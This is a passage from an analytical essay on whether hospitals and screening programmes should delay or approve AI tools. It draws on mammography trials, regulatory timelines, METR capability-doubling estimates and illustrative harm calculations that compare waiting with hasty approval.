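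The plan for Britain's EDITH trial was to enrol women until November 2028 and follow them for more than three years to count interval cancers, so the final results cannot come before late 2031. By then, the Swedish trial's software will be more than ten years old. Still, about 440,000 women in EDITH will have their mammograms read with AI in the meantime. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

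Other programmes have responded to the evidence in different ways. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI for breast screening in October 2026 (The Irish Times, *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening*, 2026). Valencia, in Spain, evaluated several vendors from 2024 and chose a product from Lunit, a different company from the one in the Swedish trial (AuntMinnie, *Spain’s Valencian Community selects Lunit AI software for breast screening program*). The Swedish results therefore support Valencia's general method but not the particular product it chose.

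In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, AI can't save work by removing a second reader. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software and would gain from faster adoption, concedes in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) that American screening needs more direct research. PRISM, a randomized American trial, had not published results by April 2026. AI-guided screening is advancing faster than insurance coverage and guidelines, according to AJMC's *AI in Breast Cancer Care Outpaces Coverage and Guidelines* (2026).

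### What hospitals, regulators and courts built

Sweden's trial shows that institutions can use a delay well, but it is weaker evidence that they usually do, because people remember it for its success. In 2025 and 2026, other institutions mostly produced guidance, registries and rules that have not yet taken effect.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on using AI responsibly. It advised hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, assess tools for risk and bias, keep monitoring them and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance was voluntary, so it protects patients only if hospitals follow it. In the Wolters Kluwer survey three months later, most health professionals still did not know their organization's main AI policies.

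Reviews by individual hospitals vary just as much. Region Skåne reviewed the evidence before endorsing AI reading, while hundreds of American hospitals started using Epic's sepsis model with little outside testing.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were not ready. By May 2026 the EU was simplifying the Act, according to E-hälsomyndigheten's *Månadsrapport omvärldsbevakning maj 2026* (2026).

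Postponing a rule about AI differs from postponing AI itself. A hospital that delays a tool can prepare before patients are exposed to it. When a legislature delays a requirement to keep logs, hospitals can keep using AI for another year without logs. The extra time could lead to better standards, but defenders of slow adoption cannot count this delay as an example of caution.

Courts have mostly acted after something has gone wrong, by punishing lawyers who file invented citations. However, the ruling that spared the law firm Butler Snow gives other firms a reason to write AI policies.

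England's registry of AI note-takers is useful, but it opened after clinicians were already widely using unapproved ones. If unapproved use usually comes first, delaying approval often protects patients less than it appears to.

A fairer test would be to take a random sample of AI proposals that hospitals postponed and check a year later whether each hospital had measured the tool's errors on its own patients, named someone responsible, and worked out how to switch the tool off. If most had done none of these, the delay would have achieved little except keeping the tool out of use.

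### How reviews age

Even a careful review can be out of date by the time it ends. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, warn that the technical information many institutions receive may be months or even years behind the newest AI. If capability doubles every d months and a review takes m months, the newest system at the end of the review is

2^(m/d)

times as capable as the one the institution has just approved, assuming it was the newest when the review began.

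The best-known estimate of d comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and measures their capability by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The estimate is 89 days for models since 2024 alone and 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

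| Length of review | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 6.9 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 13 times | 48 times | 294 times |

At the 131-day rate, a hospital that takes a year to review a model approves one that can handle tasks about a seventh as long as the newest model can. That ratio doesn't measure how many fewer mistakes the newest model would make with patients. METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI's abilities vary greatly between types of task. A 50% success rate would also be too low for most clinical work.

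The measurements are also becoming harder to make. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In January the newest models could already do most of the 228 tasks, so the two-year row of the table is an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

For some jobs, the gap hardly matters. If an approved chatbot already writes good appointment letters, a model with a time horizon seven times as long would improve them little. The gap matters more when a doctor wants help with a difficult diagnosis and knows a better model is available on a phone. If doctors tend to switch to their phones once the newest model is four times as capable as the approved one, they would reach that point after 262 days at the 131-day doubling rate.

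The formula also understates how old the approved version gets, because staff keep using it after the review ends. Suppose a hospital takes six months to review each version and starts reviewing the newest one as soon as it finishes the previous one. Each approved version is six months old when staff first get it and a year old when the next one replaces it. The gap grows from 2.6 times to 6.9 times over that period, then shrinks when staff get the next version.

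A supplier may also withdraw the version an institution has reviewed. When METR updated its estimates, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. A hospital that spent a year testing such a model could find it unavailable by the time it was approved.

Medical software has the same problem. The Swedish mammography trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). A screening programme that buys a later version has to assume it is at least as good as the one tested. This is plausible, but an update can improve the average result while making the software worse at finding one kind of cancer.

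### Approving a process for updates

An institution could approve a process for testing and introducing updates instead of approving one version. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for medical devices. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

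For a screening programme, the process might have four steps:

1. Run the new version on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known.
2. Reject it if it misses too many cancers or raises too many false alarms, using limits the programme set in advance.
3. Use it at a few centres and compare their results with the others'.
4. Introduce it everywhere, but keep the old version ready in case of problems.

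The first two steps might take days instead of years, because the programme already knows which women developed cancer, but they need a lot of data. The AI-read group in the Swedish trial had about 420 cancers, including interval cancers, so the margin of error around its 80.5% detection rate was about four percentage points. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would have about 160 cancers and a margin of about six points. One year of that hospital's data might not clearly show that a new version had lost almost all of the gain over standard reading.

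Hospitals can solve much of this problem by pooling their mammograms. They can also run the old and new versions on the same images, which is more precise because any difference in accuracy then comes only from images on which the versions disagree. EDITH's researchers plan a similar comparison towards the end of their trial, when they will run several companies' products on mammograms already collected to find out which works best with each make of scanner.

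Tests on stored images cannot show how radiologists will react to a new version. If the new version marks twice as many areas as suspicious, they may start to ignore the marks. A chatbot is even harder to test this way, because doctors use it for many different tasks and may ask it new kinds of question after an update. The programme therefore still needs the third step, and it sometimes needs a full trial when an update changes what the software does.

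Process approval also gives the institution more ways to make mistakes. If its stored cases include too few young women, every new version can pass even if it performs poorly for them. If the supplier obtains the cases, it can train the software to pass. But a hospital that reviews each version from scratch is likely to fall behind or start approving updates without looking at them.

### When waiting lowers total harm

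Whether to wait depends on what people do in the meantime as well as on the tool. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate this. Suppose that the harm per 1,000 tasks is:

- 10 in present practice, without AI;
- 14 in unsanctioned use;
- 12 in hasty sanctioned use, when the institution approves a tool before it is ready.

After approval, staff use the approved tool for 60% of tasks and an unapproved one for 10%, and do the other 30% without AI. The average harm is then

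0.6 × 12 + 0.1 × 14 + 0.3 × 10 = 11.6.

If the institution waits, staff do a share s of tasks with unapproved AI and the rest without AI. The average harm is

14s + 10(1 − s) = 10 + 4s.

Waiting does less total harm than hasty approval when 10 + 4s is less than 11.6, which is when s, the rate of unsanctioned use, is below 40%. If the rate is 20%, waiting leads to a total harm of 10.8. If it is 60%, the total is 12.4, and even a hasty approval would do less harm.

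But if the approved tool is good enough to reduce the harm from sanctioned use to 8, total harm after approval is 9.2. Waiting is then worse at any level of unsanctioned use, because total harm is 10 even when there is none.

More generally, let h₀ be the harm in present practice, hᵤ in unsanctioned use and hₛ in sanctioned use. Let a be the share of tasks that staff do with the approved tool, and r the residual unsanctioned use. Waiting is better when

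(s − r) × (hᵤ − h₀) < a × (hₛ − h₀).

The left side is the harm that approval prevents by reducing unsanctioned use, and the right side is the harm that the approved tool adds. The decision depends on both, though defenders of delay tend to think about the right side and their critics about the left.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Harm after approval | Waiting is better if unsanctioned use is |
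|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | Below 40% |
| Harm from unsanctioned use is 20 | 12.2 | Below 22% |
| Harm from unsanctioned use is 11 | 11.3 | At any level |
| Harm from sanctioned use is 11 | 11.0 | Below 25% |
| Harm from sanctioned use is 8 | 9.2 | At no level |
| Staff use the approved tool for only 30% of tasks | 11.0 | Below 25% |
| Residual unsanctioned use is 20% | 12.0 | Below 50% |

The third row may be surprising. If unsanctioned use is only slightly worse than present practice, replacing it with a hastily approved tool that is worse than both gains little. Anyone arguing for quick approval because of unsanctioned use therefore has to show that such use is both common and harmful.

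The calculation also assumes that unsanctioned use is worse than working without AI, which may be false. If a chatbot that a doctor uses without approval catches more mistakes than it causes, hᵤ is below h₀ and unsanctioned use reduces harm while the hospital waits. An approved tool could still do better, since the hospital can protect patient data and keep records.

### What a year of preparation has to achieve

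Suppose that a year's preparation would cut the harm from sanctioned use from 12 to 8. An institution that approved the tool immediately might make the same improvement by using it, which would weaken the case for waiting. Staff would discover which questions the tool answers badly, and the supplier could fix faults that nobody had noticed in testing.

This example assumes that unsanctioned use is 20% while the institution waits, and that learning by use steadily reduces harm in sanctioned use from 12 to 8 over a year. Harm in sanctioned use then averages 10 for the year, and harm across all tasks averages 10.4. The table covers five institutions over three years and gives the sum of each year's average harm per 1,000 tasks.

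| What the institution does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves now and learns within a year | 10.4 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| Waits a year and prepares | 10.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| Approves now and learns within two years | 11.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 30.0 |
| Waits a year without preparing, then learns within a year | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 30.4 |
| Approves now and never learns | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 34.8 |

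Waiting to prepare causes less total harm than approving now if an early adopter would take more than 16 months to learn through use. This break-even point rises with the amount of unsanctioned use during the wait, because that use is what makes waiting harmful. It is eight months with no unsanctioned use and two years with unsanctioned use at 40%.

If early adopters learn as fast as the others prepare, waiting lowers total harm only when unsanctioned use during the wait is below 10%, the level that remains after approval. That is unlikely, because staff usually have more reason to use an unapproved tool when they have no approved one. For most institutions in this example, waiting therefore lowers total harm only if early adopters would learn more slowly by using the system than the others do by preparing.

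A hospital that waits a year without preparing does worse than one that approves the tool now and learns within that year, because it starts learning a year later. It can still do better than a hospital that approves the tool and never learns. An institution that doesn't look for errors has little reason to expect improvement whether it waits or approves the tool now.

Before using a tool on patients, a hospital can check it against old records, write rules for confidential data and decide who is responsible for errors. But it can't learn from old records whether busy doctors will check the tool's answers. It can learn that from a limited trial, while most patients continue to get present practice. If 5% of the hospital's tasks go into a trial and it takes a year to bring the harm down to 8, everyone else can start at 8 the following year, provided that the trial's staff can pass on what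 they learned. If most of what they learned is personal skill, each department will have to learn it for itself.

### Which numbers anyone has measured

The Swedish trial measured two of the inputs for one task. Measured as interval cancers per 1,000 women, harm was 1.76 under present practice and 1.55 under careful sanctioned use. Unsanctioned use is probably close to zero, so the calculation favours adoption. But the 95% confidence interval for AI reading runs from 1.23 to 1.92, and waiting would be better if the true rate were above 1.76. The trial also used trained radiologists, and a hospital that adopted the software hastily might do worse.

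There are no comparable measurements of harm with and without approval for the general chatbots that staff use on their phones. Documented cases of leaked data and invented citations show that harm happens, but nobody knows how many uses there were for each case. Researchers have measured how many sepsis cases Epic's model missed. This is evidence of an error rate under hasty adoption, but not of how many patients were harmed.

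Surveys give some idea of the level of unsanctioned use, but they count people, and s is a share of tasks. If 15% of a hospital's clinicians use an unapproved chatbot, each for one task in ten, s is only 1.5%, but a few clinicians might use one for nearly everything. Netskope's traffic data has the same problem after approval, because it counts the accounts people use rather than the work they do with them.

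How fast institutions learn by using AI is perhaps the least known input. In the Leeds trials of computer diagnosis, doctors improved while researchers gave them feedback and got worse again afterwards, so institutions may learn from use only if someone keeps measuring the results. EDITH's researchers plan to record how readers' performance varies with their experience and with the AI product they use. If they also track each reader's performance from month to month, they could estimate how long radiologists take to learn to work with the software.
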